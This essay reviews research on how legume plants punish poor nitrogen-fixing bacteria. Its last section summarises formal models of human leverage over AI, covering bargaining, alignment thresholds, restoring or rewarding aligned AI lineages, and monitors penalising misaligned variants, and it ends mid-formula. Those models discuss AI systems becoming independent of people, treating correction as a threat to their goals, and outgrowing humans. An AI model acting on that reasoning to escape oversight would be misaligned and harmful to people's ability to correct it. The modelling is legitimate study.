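A strain can also do well by winning more nodules than its rivals, whatever it does once inside. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* (Granada Agudelo, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with nine natural strains on *Mimosa pudica*. Each plant was first given a single strain. Eight strains were about equally useful, producing shoots with a dry weight of 30 to 34 milligrams. The shoots of plants with the ninth weighed 17.6 milligrams, little more than the 13.9 milligrams of those with no bacteria.

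The team then tested all 36 pairs and measured the DNA of each strain in the nodules after four weeks. In 29 pairs, at least one strain did better or worse than expected from how it performed on its own, and in 15 of those pairs one strain disappeared from the nodules. Differences in the ability to win nodules probably explain at least 20 of the 29 cases. Effects inside the nodules were rarer and usually weaker.

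Strains that were almost equally useful to mimosa plants had very different success. In mixtures of eight strains, a single one, *Paraburkholderia phymatum*, made up at least 70 per cent of the bacteria in four experiments out of six. This was not because it helped the plant more. It may respond better to substances that mimosa roots release, and it has a molecular weapon that it uses against related bacteria, though mutants without the weapon still compete well for nodules.

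However, the poorest partner, a strain that barely helped the plant, was usually outcompeted, disappearing in six of its eight pairings. The experiment shows that a strain can win nodules for reasons unrelated to how much it benefits the plant, which would sometimes help a cheat and sometimes hurt one.

A strain called T4, which came from barrel medic or one of its relatives, is a poor partner but highly competitive at forming nodules, according to Magne, Massot and colleagues in *Atypical rhizobia trigger nodulation and pathogenesis on the same legume hosts*. Its nodules fix no nitrogen, and it can also cause disease in the same plants. Plants also cannot always rely on choosing well among ordinary strains. *Alfalfa varieties can weakly choose beneficial nitrogen-fixing bacteria* describes 117 strains isolated from nodules less than three metres apart in one field. The strains varied greatly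 in how much nitrogen they fixed, but the alfalfa varieties only weakly preferred the better ones.

Being good at getting in leaves q and s unchanged, since the plant can detect and punish the strain as before. The strain gains because it has more nodules to reproduce in. If a cheat wins k times as many nodules as a helper, it comes out ahead when

k(1 − qs) > 1 − c

With the same values as before, k must exceed about 1.27, so a cheat that won 30 per cent more nodules than a helper could outgrow it despite a sanction that would otherwise prevent this. A pea plant would also punish the cheat less if it filled most of the plant's nodules, as *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* found.

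This advantage may not last. Suppose a descendant of a very competitive nitrogen-fixing strain loses the ability to fix nitrogen. It can still displace less competitive helpers, but its relatives that still fix nitrogen occupy just as many nodules and avoid the sanction, so they should eventually displace it. Competitiveness can protect a cheat from these relatives only if not fixing nitrogen frees resources that help it get into roots. In that case the cheat saves more by not helping, which raises c.

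Competition between strains can also produce losses that look like sanctions. Granada Agudelo and colleagues found that one strain had only about a tenth as many living bacteria in its nodules when it shared the plant with a particular rival. When they disabled the rival's *nifH* gene so that it could not fix nitrogen, the first strain's DNA in its nodules still fell by a similar amount. If the plant had been comparing how much nitrogen the strains supplied, the loss should have disappeared.

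### Changing how the plant responds

Some rhizobia make substances that alter the plant's chemistry, such as rhizobitoxine, which blocks an enzyme that plants need to make the hormone ethylene. Legumes use ethylene to limit how many nodules they form, so a strain that suppresses it can sometimes form more.

Will Ratcliff and Ford Denison (2009) tested whether rhizobitoxine also benefits bacteria once inside a nodule by measuring polyhydroxybutyrate, the storage compound that helps rhizobia survive in the soil between hosts. Strains that made rhizobitoxine accumulated more polyhydroxybutyrate than competing strains, and the plants grew less. The bacteria therefore gained at the plants' expense, a pattern that cheating should produce but that biologists have seldom found.

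A strain that makes rhizobitoxine can gain without giving up nitrogen fixation. Its extra stores increase the benefit of exploiting the plant, which has the same effect as raising c. If legumes also use ethylene to restrict poor nodules, rhizobitoxine would lower s as well. Larger stores alone do not show that a sanction has failed, because the bacteria might have received more carbon from the plant or stored more of the same supply.

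HrrP, an enzyme in some strains of the bacteria that live with alfalfa and barrel medic, disrupts a different part of the plant's control. Both plants make NCR peptides, small proteins that help turn the bacteria into bacteroids. These peptides can kill rhizobia, but in nodules they mainly stop the bacteria from dividing. Price, Tanner and colleagues (2015) found that HrrP cuts up many of barrel medic's NCR peptides. On some plants, strains with the enzyme multiplied more in the nodules, but nitrogen fixation failed. These effects occurred only when the enzyme was active, so the gene was probably not just a marker for some other difference between strains.

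To serve these plants, a rhizobium turns into a bacteroid, which can't reproduce. A strain that prevents the change keeps its ability to reproduce and also saves the energy it would have spent on fixing nitrogen, so HrrP raises c. Suppose it raises c from 0.3 to 0.5 while q and s stay at 0.9 and 0.5. The sanction still removes 45 per cent of the cheat's resources on average, but this is no longer enough to deter it. HrrP may also lower s, if destroying the peptides protects the bacteria from the plant's attempts to restrict them.

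Whether the HrrP enzyme stopped nitrogen fixation depended on the genes of both the plant and the bacterium, so a strain that exploits one host may do no harm to another. AK83, the non-fixing strain in Checcucci and colleagues' experiment, also has the gene for HrrP. But it lacks other genes that it may need to fix nitrogen, so its behaviour in alfalfa is weak evidence for what the enzyme does.

### Arriving too late for punishment

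Sanctions take time, and a partner that reproduces before they start or arrives after they end can avoid them. In mimosa, the non-fixing strain did no worse than the fixing one for the first two weeks, and a clear difference between their nodules appeared only at three weeks. In simulations of successive plant generations, Daubech and colleagues found that a rare fixing strain could take over from a non-fixing one, but its chance of doing so depended partly on how long each generation lasted.

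Mediocre strains may also benefit from a delay. Underwood and colleagues found that punished pea nodules with a mediocre strain still had more bacteroids than nodules with a strain that fixed no nitrogen. They suggest that the plant supports a mediocre nodule until it becomes clear that others are doing better, and by then the nodule has already grown. Such a delay lowers s because the penalty applies for only part of the bacteria's time in the nodule.

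The yucca moth *Tegeticula corruptrix* avoids punishment by arriving late. Its larvae eat yucca seeds, but it does not pollinate the plants. Jadeja and Tenhumberg explain that it appears later in the season than the pollinating moths and lays its eggs only in fruit, usually more than two weeks after pollination. By then, yuccas rarely drop fruit.

A moth whose flower falls loses every egg in it, so s is 1. However, *T. corruptrix* almost never suffers this penalty (q is close to zero), so the penalty cannot deter it from cheating. Cheating also saves it the time and effort of collecting and delivering pollen.

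A yucca that could drop fruit later would not necessarily benefit. Suppose a fruit has 200 seeds, the pollinator's larvae eat 40 of them and the late moth's larvae eat 60. The plant still gets 100 seeds if it keeps the fruit. If it drops the fruit after flowering has ended, it loses those 100 seeds and has no younger flowers to put its resources into. It also kills the pollinator's larvae, which share the fruit with the cheat's.

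Late egg-laying has a limit, because *T. corruptrix* needs fruit that another moth has pollinated. If the species became so common that its larvae left few seeds for the plant or little food for the pollinator's larvae, it would eventually have fewer fruits to use.

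## When does a host lose the power or the incentive to punish?

A host can leave a poor partner unpunished, even one that does not hide its poor service, because it has nothing better to replace it with. A pea plant whose nodules mostly hold mediocre bacteria still depends on the nitrogen they supply. Other hosts no longer need the service or have more urgent uses for their resources, and a few may be attacked if they resist.

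### When most of the partners are poor

In *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, Thomas Underwood and Philip Poole tested what happens when good partners are scarce. They used three strains of pea rhizobia derived from the same parent. One fixed nitrogen at the normal rate. The second lacked a gene that the bacteria need to respire at the low oxygen levels inside a nodule, and fixed about 67 per cent as much. The third, the intermediate strain from the 2021 Oxford experiment, fixed about 43 per cent as much as the normal strain by their measurements, though Underwood and colleagues had put it at about 30 per cent.

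In the main experiment, peas received the normal strain and the 43 per cent strain in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. After 28 days, the researchers counted each strain's nodules and measured the five largest on each plant. As in earlier work on peas, each strain's share of the nodules matched its share of the mixture, so the plants had not kept the poorer strain out. But they treated it differently depending on how common it was. Its nodules were small when it held few of them and larger when it held more, and its share accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in their size. The normal strain's nodules were about the same size whatever its share.

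Some invented numbers show why a plant might respond this way. Suppose a pea has 100 nodules and needs 60 units of nitrogen. A good nodule supplies 1 unit and a poor one 0.43. With 90 good nodules, the plant has more than enough nitrogen and can starve the other ten. With only ten good nodules, it gets about 49 units, which is already too little. Starving the 90 poor nodules would leave it with 10 units, plus any extra the good ones could supply.

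Underwood and Poole conclude that a poor strain escapes sanctions if it dominates the nodules. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because even when the strain held its largest share of the nodules, they only approached the size of the good strain's. They also measured size at four weeks, before punishment reduces the number of bacteria able to reproduce, so a later count of those bacteria would better indicate how many descendants the strain leaves.

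The result may not apply to a strain that fixes no nitrogen. A plant short of nitrogen can benefit from feeding a nodule that supplies 43 per cent of the normal amount, but it gains nothing from feeding one that supplies none, however common such nodules are. The theory of tolerance also predicts that a host should keep a mediocre partner only if it has no better use for the resources. Dominance therefore probably protects mediocre strains better than it protects complete cheats.

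If a strain is punished less as it becomes more common, whether it spreads can depend on how common it is at the start. Suppose the loss from a sanction, s, falls steadily from 0.6 when a strain is rare to zero when it holds every nodule. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the condition for deterring cheats, qs > c, holds only while the strain has less than about 44 per cent of the nodules. The strain declines if it starts below that share and spreads if it starts above it. Fig wasps without pollen, by contrast, face a higher risk of punishment as they become more common.

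This matters to farmers who add good rhizobia to their fields. If the new strain occupies too few nodules, the plants may keep supporting the poorer strains already in the soil, which could displace the new one.

### Can a poor strain hide on one part of the root?

If a plant compared only neighbouring nodules, a poor strain could escape punishment by clustering together. To test this, Underwood and Poole cut the tips off the main roots of pea seedlings and split the side roots between two pots. Some plants received the normal strain in one pot and the 43 per cent strain in the other, while others received both strains in both pots. The normal strain's nodules were larger in both arrangements, and neither strain's nodule size differed detectably between them. A poor strain's share of the whole plant's nodules therefore seems to matter, but not which strain is nearby.

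They also tested whether peas could detect smaller differences. Nodules with the 67 per cent strain were smaller when the plant also hosted the normal strain than when it hosted the 67 per cent strain alone. Nodules with the 43 per cent strain were smaller when either of the other strains was present, so the plants responded to a difference of 24 percentage points. The experiment did not include a strain that fixed, say, 95 per cent of the normal amount, so service might still decline in steps too small for the plant to detect.

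Underwood and Poole suggest that the plant in effect determines how many nodules it must support to meet its nitrogen need. That need can change when the plant gets nitrogen from another source.

### When the soil supplies the nitrogen

Experiments disagree about how soil nitrogen affects sanctions. Kiers and colleagues reported that nitrate made soybean sanctions more severe, but Oono and colleagues later described the same experiment as showing that good and poor nodules shrank in proportion. Regus, Gano and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus is not altered*, found no clear effect of nitrogen in the small Californian legume *Acmispon strigosus*, then called *Lotus strigosus*. They paired a bacterial strain that doesn't benefit the plant with each of three strains that do. Half the plants received no nitrogen, and half received as much as they could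 use for growth.

In the autumn experiment, the fertilised plants grew no better with rhizobia than without them, but still favoured the good strains. Across all treatments, the useless strain got into only 22 of the 163 nodules examined. Fertiliser did not detectably change how many nodules it occupied or how well it did inside them. But the researchers sampled only three or four plants per treatment for these measurements, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In one fertilised group, the useless strain averaged about five times as many bacteria as its rival, although the difference was not statistically significant.

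By contrast, *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* reports that fertilised *Lotus japonicus* stopped discriminating between fixing and non-fixing rhizobia. The study used four forms of nitrogen, and the fertilised plants formed only miniature nodules with few bacteria in them.

Strain choice may explain part of this disagreement. The two *L. japonicus* strains were nearly identical except that one could not fix nitrogen, so the plant had little else to distinguish them by. The strains in the Californian experiment differed in many genes, and the plants may have recognised the useless one by some other trait, which fertiliser would not hide. The soybean result fits this explanation less easily, because those plants also had only nitrogen to go by, but they may have received too little nitrate to do without their nodules.

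Both experiments on *Lotus* used a strain that gives the plant nothing. Oono and colleagues instead tested a mediocre strain in common beans. It was an ordinary strain that stores some of its carbon as polyhydroxybutyrate, which helps rhizobia survive in the soil. They compared it with a mutant that could not make this compound and fixed more nitrogen per unit of carbon respired. Each strain occupied half of the plant's roots.

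| Average on plants with both strains | No nitrate | High nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a nodule with the mediocre strain | 3.1 mg | 1.6 mg |
| Weight of a nodule with the more efficient strain | 4.3 mg | 1.9 mg |
| Reserves in each cell of the mediocre strain | 0.17 pg | 0.08 pg |

Nitrate reduced the gap in nodule size until it was undetectable, which would seem to help the mediocre strain, but the strain also lost about half of the reserves it gained by fixing less nitrogen. In terms of qs > c, nitrate may have lowered both s and c. The evidence that nitrate weakened sanctions is modest, because the difference in nodule weight was not quite statistically significant even without nitrate.

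A plant that shrinks all its nodules protects itself well by giving little carbon to any bacteria, but it no longer gives good strains an advantage over bad ones. With few bacteria returning from nodules to the soil, a strain's success would depend more on how well it lives in the soil, where fixing nitrogen for a plant is no use.

### What happens to rhizobia in fertilised fields?

Long-term fertilisation can leave legumes with worse bacteria. The University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* describes a study published in 2015 by Dylan Weese, Katy Heath and others. In each of six Michigan fields, they took rhizobia from legume nodules in one plot that had received nitrogen for more than two decades and one that had received none. They then gave the rhizobia to plants in a greenhouse. Plants with bacteria from the fertilised plots grew 17 to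 30 per cent less and had less chlorophyll than those with bacteria from the unfertilised plots.

The same families of rhizobia lived in both kinds of plot, which suggested that the bacteria had evolved to be less useful. In *Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, Klinger, Lau and Heath (2016) traced part of the variation in how useful the bacteria were to genes on a plasmid, a separate piece of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

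For *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) returned to the site after 33 years of fertilisation. This time they gave clover seedlings a slurry of whole soil instead of isolated strains. Seedlings given soil from the fertilised plots grew 55 per cent less above ground, a much larger loss than in the 2015 study.

Whole soil probably had a larger effect because the clover's partners had become scarcer as well as less beneficial. Its main partner was about a third as abundant in the fertilised soil, and seedlings were less likely to form nodules where it was rare. A type of plasmid associated with low benefit to the plant was also more than 28 times as common in the nodules of plants given fertilised soil. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the loss to scarcity and half to the decline in partner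 quality. Their estimate for scarcity was larger, but too imprecise to show a real difference.

None of this shows that the clover had stopped punishing poor strains. Bedwell and colleagues consider weaker sanctions only one possible cause. Nitrogen also helps other plants crowd out and shade legumes. If fertiliser removed nine-tenths of the clover in a plot, the remaining plants could punish poor strains as strictly as before, but far fewer bacteria would enter a nodule and face a sanction.

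GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes an experiment that aims to separate the effects of nitrogen, light and the number of legumes. The decline may not happen everywhere. Oono and colleagues cite a field study that found little effect of crop management on how well rhizobia served their hosts, though the treatments also changed soil properties besides nitrogen.

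### Crops bred on rich soil

Fertiliser could also weaken sanctions through crop breeding. If breeders select plants in nitrogen-rich soil, a plant that wastes carbon on nodules that fix little nitrogen may yield almost as much as one that punishes them. The crop can then lose the ability to punish without breeders noticing.

*Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* summarises a 2007 experiment in which Toby Kiers and others gave a mixture of effective and ineffective rhizobia to six soybean cultivars representing 60 years of breeding. The older cultivars came closer than the newer ones to the yield they could reach with effective rhizobia alone, and they also produced more seed.

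Breeding changes yield for many reasons, so each cultivar should be compared with its own potential. If one soybean produces 100 grams of seed with good bacteria and 90 with the mixture, and another produces 120 and 84, the second has lost more to bad partners (30% against 10%), even though its potential is higher. The results suggest that newer soybeans cope less well with ineffective strains. They do not show whether the plants let in more of these strains or punished them less after letting them in. The comparison also covered only six cultivars, and relaxed selection is only one possible cause. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* points out that breeders may have favoured some agricultural trait whose genes also make the plant worse at managing its bacteria.

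Other crops have changed in different ways. According to *Influence of organic plant breeding on the rhizosphere microbiome of common bean*, modern beans form nodules with a wider range of rhizobia, including some that cannot fix nitrogen for them. Cultivated peas and broad beans, by contrast, accept a narrower range than some of their wild relatives. *Managing Friends and Foes* found that a cultivated pea and a wild pea from Ukraine were about equally good at sanctions. Because it compared only one plant line of each kind, this result is weak evidence about domestication in general, but it does show that a crop can keep its sanctions.

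### Sanctions during an aphid attack

A host that could gain by punishing a cheat may also have to defend itself against another threat. In *Managing Friends and Foes*, three days of aphid attack weakened peas' sanctions within mixed nodules but not between nodules. Each attacked plant had either five virus-free aphids or seven that carried a plant virus, and the researchers examined the nodules about two weeks later.

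Without aphids, the fixing strain took up 39 per cent more space in mixed nodules than the non-fixing strain. This advantage disappeared when aphids fed on the plant, whether or not they carried the virus, so the plant's response to feeding may be enough to weaken sanctions within nodules.

Plants that discriminated more strongly within nodules also contained more virus, as they would if sanctions drew resources away from defence. This evidence is much weaker because it comes from only 20 plants, the correlation only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers controlled neither the sanctions nor the amount of virus. Infection could have changed how the plants treated their bacteria, or some other difference between plants could have affected both.

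Timing may also partly explain the contrast between the two kinds of sanction. A plant can quickly kill cells around one strain in a mixed nodule, but a change in how fast whole nodules grow takes longer to show, and two weeks may have been too short to detect it. It is also uncertain what the aphids interrupted, because Underwood and colleagues found no sign that peas discriminate within mixed nodules even without aphids.

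If sanctions between nodules still work, an attack should do limited damage, because only about 15 per cent of the nodules in the experiment were mixed. In the earlier example, piggybacking defeated sanctions when about a third were mixed. Plants that form mostly single-strain nodules would suffer even less.

### When resistance brings retaliation

A host may also tolerate a bad partner because getting rid of it provokes an attack. The best-known experiment on this concerns the brown-headed cowbird, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise its young. The cowbird is a parasite, not a mutualist, but its host faces a similar choice between accepting a loss and acting against the bird that causes it.

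Jeffrey Hoover and Scott Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*, studied prothonotary warblers, small songbirds that accept cowbird eggs. They protected the warblers' nests from other predators and removed the cowbird's egg from some of them, as if the host had thrown it out. Where cowbirds could still get in, 56 per cent of these nests were raided, compared with 6 per cent of nests that kept the cowbird's egg. No nests were raided when the researchers shut cowbirds out after removing the egg. Overall, nests without the egg produced 60 per cent fewer young warblers than nests that kept it.

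The results are good evidence that cowbirds raided the nests, but weaker evidence that they did so in retaliation. Cowbirds also seemed to raid 20 per cent of the nests in which they had never laid. A warbler that loses its brood often starts another, which gives a cowbird a new chance to lay, and cowbirds laid in 85 per cent of the replacement nests. They might therefore raid any nest that lacks a cowbird egg, a strategy known as farming. Raids were much more common after a cowbird egg had been removed, which farming alone does not obviously explain, but a cowbird may be more likely to return to a nest it has laid in because it already knows where to find it.

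Whatever causes the raids, they could make rejecting the cowbird's egg a bad strategy for the warbler. Suppose a pair raises four young in a nest without a cowbird and three in a nest with one. A pair that keeps the egg and faces a 6 per cent risk of a raid can expect about 2.8 young, while a pair that rejects it and faces a 56 per cent risk can expect about 1.8. If the risk after rejection were 20 per cent, the pair could expect 3.2 young, and rejection would be worthwhile. These figures leave out any second brood.

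The experiment does not show that warblers accept cowbird eggs because of the raids. The researchers, not the warblers, removed the eggs, and warblers may never have evolved the ability to recognise or remove them. Retaliation also requires a partner that survives rejection and can reach the host again, which is true of cowbirds but not of moth larvae in a fallen yucca flower.

### What happens in the long run?

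Poor partners could persist indefinitely if hosts often lack the power or the incentive to punish them. Underwood and Poole suggest that hosts' leniency towards dominant strains may explain why sanctions have not eliminated poor rhizobia in the wild. They infer this from plants grown in pots. To test it, researchers would have to follow strains in the field and see whether poor ones persist mainly where they are already common.

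Events outside the plant may also reduce the advantage that sanctions give good strains. Before rhizobia can infect another root, they must escape the old nodule and survive in the soil. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* notes that slow escape and predators can each reduce their numbers far below those in the nodules. Good strains would lose some of their advantage if they suffered more from either, but it is not known whether they do.

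A mutualism can also end. In *Ficus microcarpa*, weak sanctions may have allowed one wasp species to stop pollinating while another continued, so the tree kept one pollinator and gained a parasite. Some relatives of legumes seem to have gone further and lost their nodules.

Maximilian Griesmann and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of 37 plant species in *Phylogenomics reveals multiple losses of nitrogen-fixing root nodule symbiosis*. Legumes belong to a larger group of flowering plants in which species with nodules are scattered among many without them. In ten of the 13 species they compared from this group that form no nodules, *NIN*, a gene plants need to make nodules, was missing or damaged. The pattern of damage indicated that different lineages had lost the gene independently.

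This supports the view that nodules evolved once and then disappeared several times, which *Transcriptomic analysis of Mesoamerican and Andean Phaseolus vulgaris accessions* also favours. The losses may not all have happened through *NIN*, since three of the 13 species showed no such damage and *Functional NIN persists in non-nodulating plants* also reports working copies of the gene in plants without nodules.

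Underwood and Poole propose that poor rhizobia may have caused some of these losses. If a strain escaped sanctions and displaced better ones, the plant would be feeding bacteria that gave it too little in return, and selection could favour plants that formed no nodules. But genomes show that nodules disappeared, not how good the bacteria were at the time. Plants might just as well have lost their nodules in soil so rich in nitrogen that even excellent bacteria were not worth feeding. Legumes can do without nodules when farmers supply the nitrogen, as some modern snap beans do, including the cultivars Pismo and Cosmos.

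Regus and colleagues point out that hosts in rich soil might evolve stricter rather than weaker control, supporting only the rhizobia that still provided a net benefit. Their eight-week experiment could not show which way the plants would evolve.

Researchers are trying to engineer cereals that house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, but Underwood and Poole expect the symbiosis to fail unless the cereal can also impose sanctions. Even a cereal that could do so might stop telling good strains from bad in fertilised soil, as *Lotus japonicus* did.

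## What do formal models say about human sanctions on AI that depends on people?

A legume can cut off a poor nodule because the bacteria inside depend on the plant's carbon. People have similar leverage over AI systems that need human labour, chips and electricity. Two mathematical models from November 2026 address how long people could keep this leverage and what it could achieve. Mohseni treats humans and AI as two parties that divide resources between them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao model families of AI systems that compete to multiply. Neither model uses measurements of real AI systems, so the results show what follows from certain assumptions and can't be used to estimate how likely any outcome is.

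### What can humans withhold?

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Suppose at first that the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Three quantities then determine whether humans can still be as well off as they were before AI.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could still produce if humans contributed nothing. It ranges from 0 for an AI that can produce nothing without people to 1 for an AI that doesn't need them. γ is the loss that humans could impose on the AI if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of its full output. Finally, x_h is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI, when they had all the resources. They can now manage with less because AI makes resources more productive in their hands. In the formula that Mohseni uses for calculations, a fourfold rise in productivity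 reduces x_h to a quarter.

If the AI leaves humans a share x, it produces 1 − x of its full output. If there is no agreement, it produces θ and loses γ. It therefore does better to cooperate only when 1 − x is more than θ − γ, so the most it will leave to humans is (1 − θ) + γ. Humans can be as well off as before only if this is more than they need:

(1 − θ) + γ > x_h

Suppose humans cannot impose any cost (γ = 0), x_h is 0.25, and humans need no more than this to keep supplying their labour. Let the AI's full output be 100 units. If θ is 0.6, the AI produces 60 units alone and 75 if it leaves humans a quarter of the resources, so a deal can benefit both. At θ = 0.75, it produces 75 units either way, and exchange can no longer keep humans as well off as they were. At θ = 0.9, it would leave them at most a tenth of the resources.

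The limit is the same for a more capable AI, since a tenfold increase in output would turn 60 and 75 units into 600 and 750. But greater capability can weaken the threat of imposing costs. Suppose θ is 0.9 and humans could destroy 20 of the AI's 100 units. Then γ is 0.2 and humans' total leverage is 0.3, which is enough. If the AI's full output grows to 1,000 units and humans can still destroy only 20, γ falls to 0.02 and their total leverage to 0.12. Mohseni assumes that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable, and does not derive this from the model.

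An arrangement that lasts only because of such a threat isn't a mutualism. An AI that could produce 90 units alone, but accepts 75 to avoid losing 20, would do better in a world without humans.

Even when a good enough deal exists, humans may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the bargaining failed. For humans, that may be less than they had before AI, for example if they would lose land and energy to it. Suppose a breakdown would leave humans with half their earlier welfare. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then need to offer them only slightly more than that half, even if it depended on them completely, as long as this was enough to sustain their labour. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but without alignment the two sides reached one in only 36.8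 per cent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges that Mohseni chose.

Competition between AIs for human help would raise the human share, but only up to 1 − θ, because beyond that point the winning AI would do better alone. Even if human work still adds something, an AI gains by doing without humans when their share of the resources is larger than the share of output they add, for example if they need a quarter of the resources but add a tenth of the output.

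### How aligned must an independent AI be?

Once an AI needs nothing from humans and cannot be threatened by them, humans can stay as well off as before only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight α. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own goal output plus α times human welfare, so α is 0 for an AI that ignores humans and 1 for a perfectly aligned one. The payoff describes what the AI reliably acts to bring about, whether or not it has feelings.

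Let κ be the AI's capability, meaning the goal output it gets from each unit of resources. Leaving humans the share x_h costs it κx_h in goal output and gives humans their earlier level of welfare, b. The AI gains from this only if α × b is more than (1 − α) × κx_h. Its alignment must therefore satisfy

α > κx_h / (κx_h + b)

In the model's units, b is about 0.63. With x_h at 0.25, the lower bound on the alignment an AI needs is 0.28 for a capability of 1, 0.80 for a capability of 10 and 0.975 for a capability of 100. The alignment needed can be higher than this bound. For example, an AI with a capability of 10 and nearly all the bargaining power would need about 0.87.

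A figure such as 0.80 means little by itself, because it depends on the units used to measure goal output and human welfare. The rise towards 1 occurs whatever the units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from another unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value humans would get from that unit. This could be true of an AI that can always use more resources to pursue its goal, but would be false of one whose goal a fixed amount of resources could satisfy.

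The premise also fails if AI reduces human needs as quickly as it becomes more capable. If κ rises from 10 to 100 while x_h falls from 0.25 to 0.025, the bound stays at 0.80. The premise strongly affects Mohseni's calculations. About 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and none did when the value did not grow.

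People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as have enough resources. Mohseni shows that the AI must then be at least partly aligned, even if its goal is limited, at least when it has nearly all the bargaining power. Better oversight raises the alignment required, because a more likely correction is a greater threat to the AI's goal. If human welfare depends equally on control and consumption, and the AI's goal is fully satisfied, the minimum alignment rises from 0.5 to 0.67 as the chance of correction increases from 50 to 100 per cent.

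Humans could try to use their leverage early by halting development before AI becomes independent. In a two-stage version of the model, they can either halt and keep the present deal or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. The AI cannot commit to future terms, so humans may halt even when some later deal would be better for both. In one worked example, these wasteful halts occurred in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI had no alignment and in 86 per cent if its alignment was 0.8. Moderate alignment made them more common because it gave humans a better deal in the first stage, so they had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment passed about 0.995.

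### Restoring the AI systems that helped

Lo and Zhao study another form of leverage, people's ability to restore AI systems after a failure. They model lineages, such as the many copies of one family of models. Members of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a fault or a cut in energy supply can hit all of them at once. They count computing power in small, equal units called instances and define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment.

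In each generation, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more instances, so self-directed instances multiply faster when there is no failure. Each generation has a probability p of a shared failure, after which instances need to be restored. Humans restore an aligned instance with probability a and a self-directed one with probability 1 − a, so a measures how accurately they target their help.

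Targeting is essential because a general benefit to humans gives an aligned lineage no advantage over its competitors. If its services make people richer and those people restore all lineages equally, its competitors gain just as much without helping. Strains of rhizobia that share a pea plant have the same problem.

Suppose that humans restore only aligned instances and that no lineage can restore itself. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which destroys it. A fully aligned lineage survives failures but grows more slowly between them. A mixed lineage can outgrow both in the long run, because growth multiplies across generations and one very bad generation can undo many good ones. Alignment works like insurance, and selection favours an aligned share of p/c, up to 1.

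In the general case, lineages can partly restore themselves and humans make mistakes. If h is a lineage's own capacity for restoration divided by that of humans, and humans give no rewards in normal times, the aligned share that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − a)/(2a − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2a − 1)

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to do without human help. A negative result means selection favours no alignment.

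Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of generations (p = 0.02), alignment uses a tenth of an instance's resources (c = 0.1), humans target with 95 per cent accuracy (a = 0.95), and a lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as humans can (h = 0.1). The three terms are then 0.20, 0.054 and 0.109, so selection favours an aligned share of about 4 per cent. If the lineage could not restore itself, the share would be about 15 per cent. The share falls to zero once h exceeds about 0.13, which is far below human capacity. Perfect targeting would raise that limit only to about 0.20.

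Selection can also push h upwards, because a lineage can put resources into its ability to restore itself instead of into alignment. Lo and Zhao find that selection switches abruptly from alignment to self-reliance once self-reliance provides more restoration for the same resources. Growth can have a similar effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances and the AI population doubles, each instance would get half as much help on average. Starting from h = 0.05 in the example, one doubling would reduce the aligned share from about 9 to 4 per cent, and a second would eliminate it.

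An aligned share of 4 per cent may also be too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. Suppose AI can outgrow humans without their help, the two kinds of activity are equally powerful, and their influence has no upper limit. Humans then eventually die out unless more than half of AI activity is aligned. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population leaves it more vulnerable to failures. In a version of the model where AI's influence has an upper limit, this vulnerability prevents AI from driving humans to extinction.

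Rewards in normal times can be far more effective than restoration after rare failures. Let B be the extra growth that humans give an instance they reward, as a fraction of its normal growth. Selection favours full alignment when

(2a − 1)B ≥ c

With the same accuracy and cost as before, the reward B needs to be only about 0.11. An aligned instance would then do at least as well as a self-directed one in every generation, which would raise the aligned share from 4 to 100 per cent. When Lo and Zhao drew values at random from wide ranges, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4 per cent of draws without rewards and 36.4 per cent with B at 0.20. Both figures assume that AI cannot restore itself and, like Mohseni's percentages, they are not forecasts.

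The insurance argument also requires the instances in a lineage to act independently. If they all did the same thing in each generation, the lineage could not spread its risk. Under Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, selection in the example would favour zero alignment even if the lineage had no capacity of its own. Rewards would still work, because they do not rely on a mixture of behaviours.

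### Penalties and ways around them

Humans can also penalise misaligned systems directly. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants in which an aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a of its resources and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − qσ, while an aligned variant keeps 1 − x_a. Misaligned variants therefore spread when

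qσ < x_a

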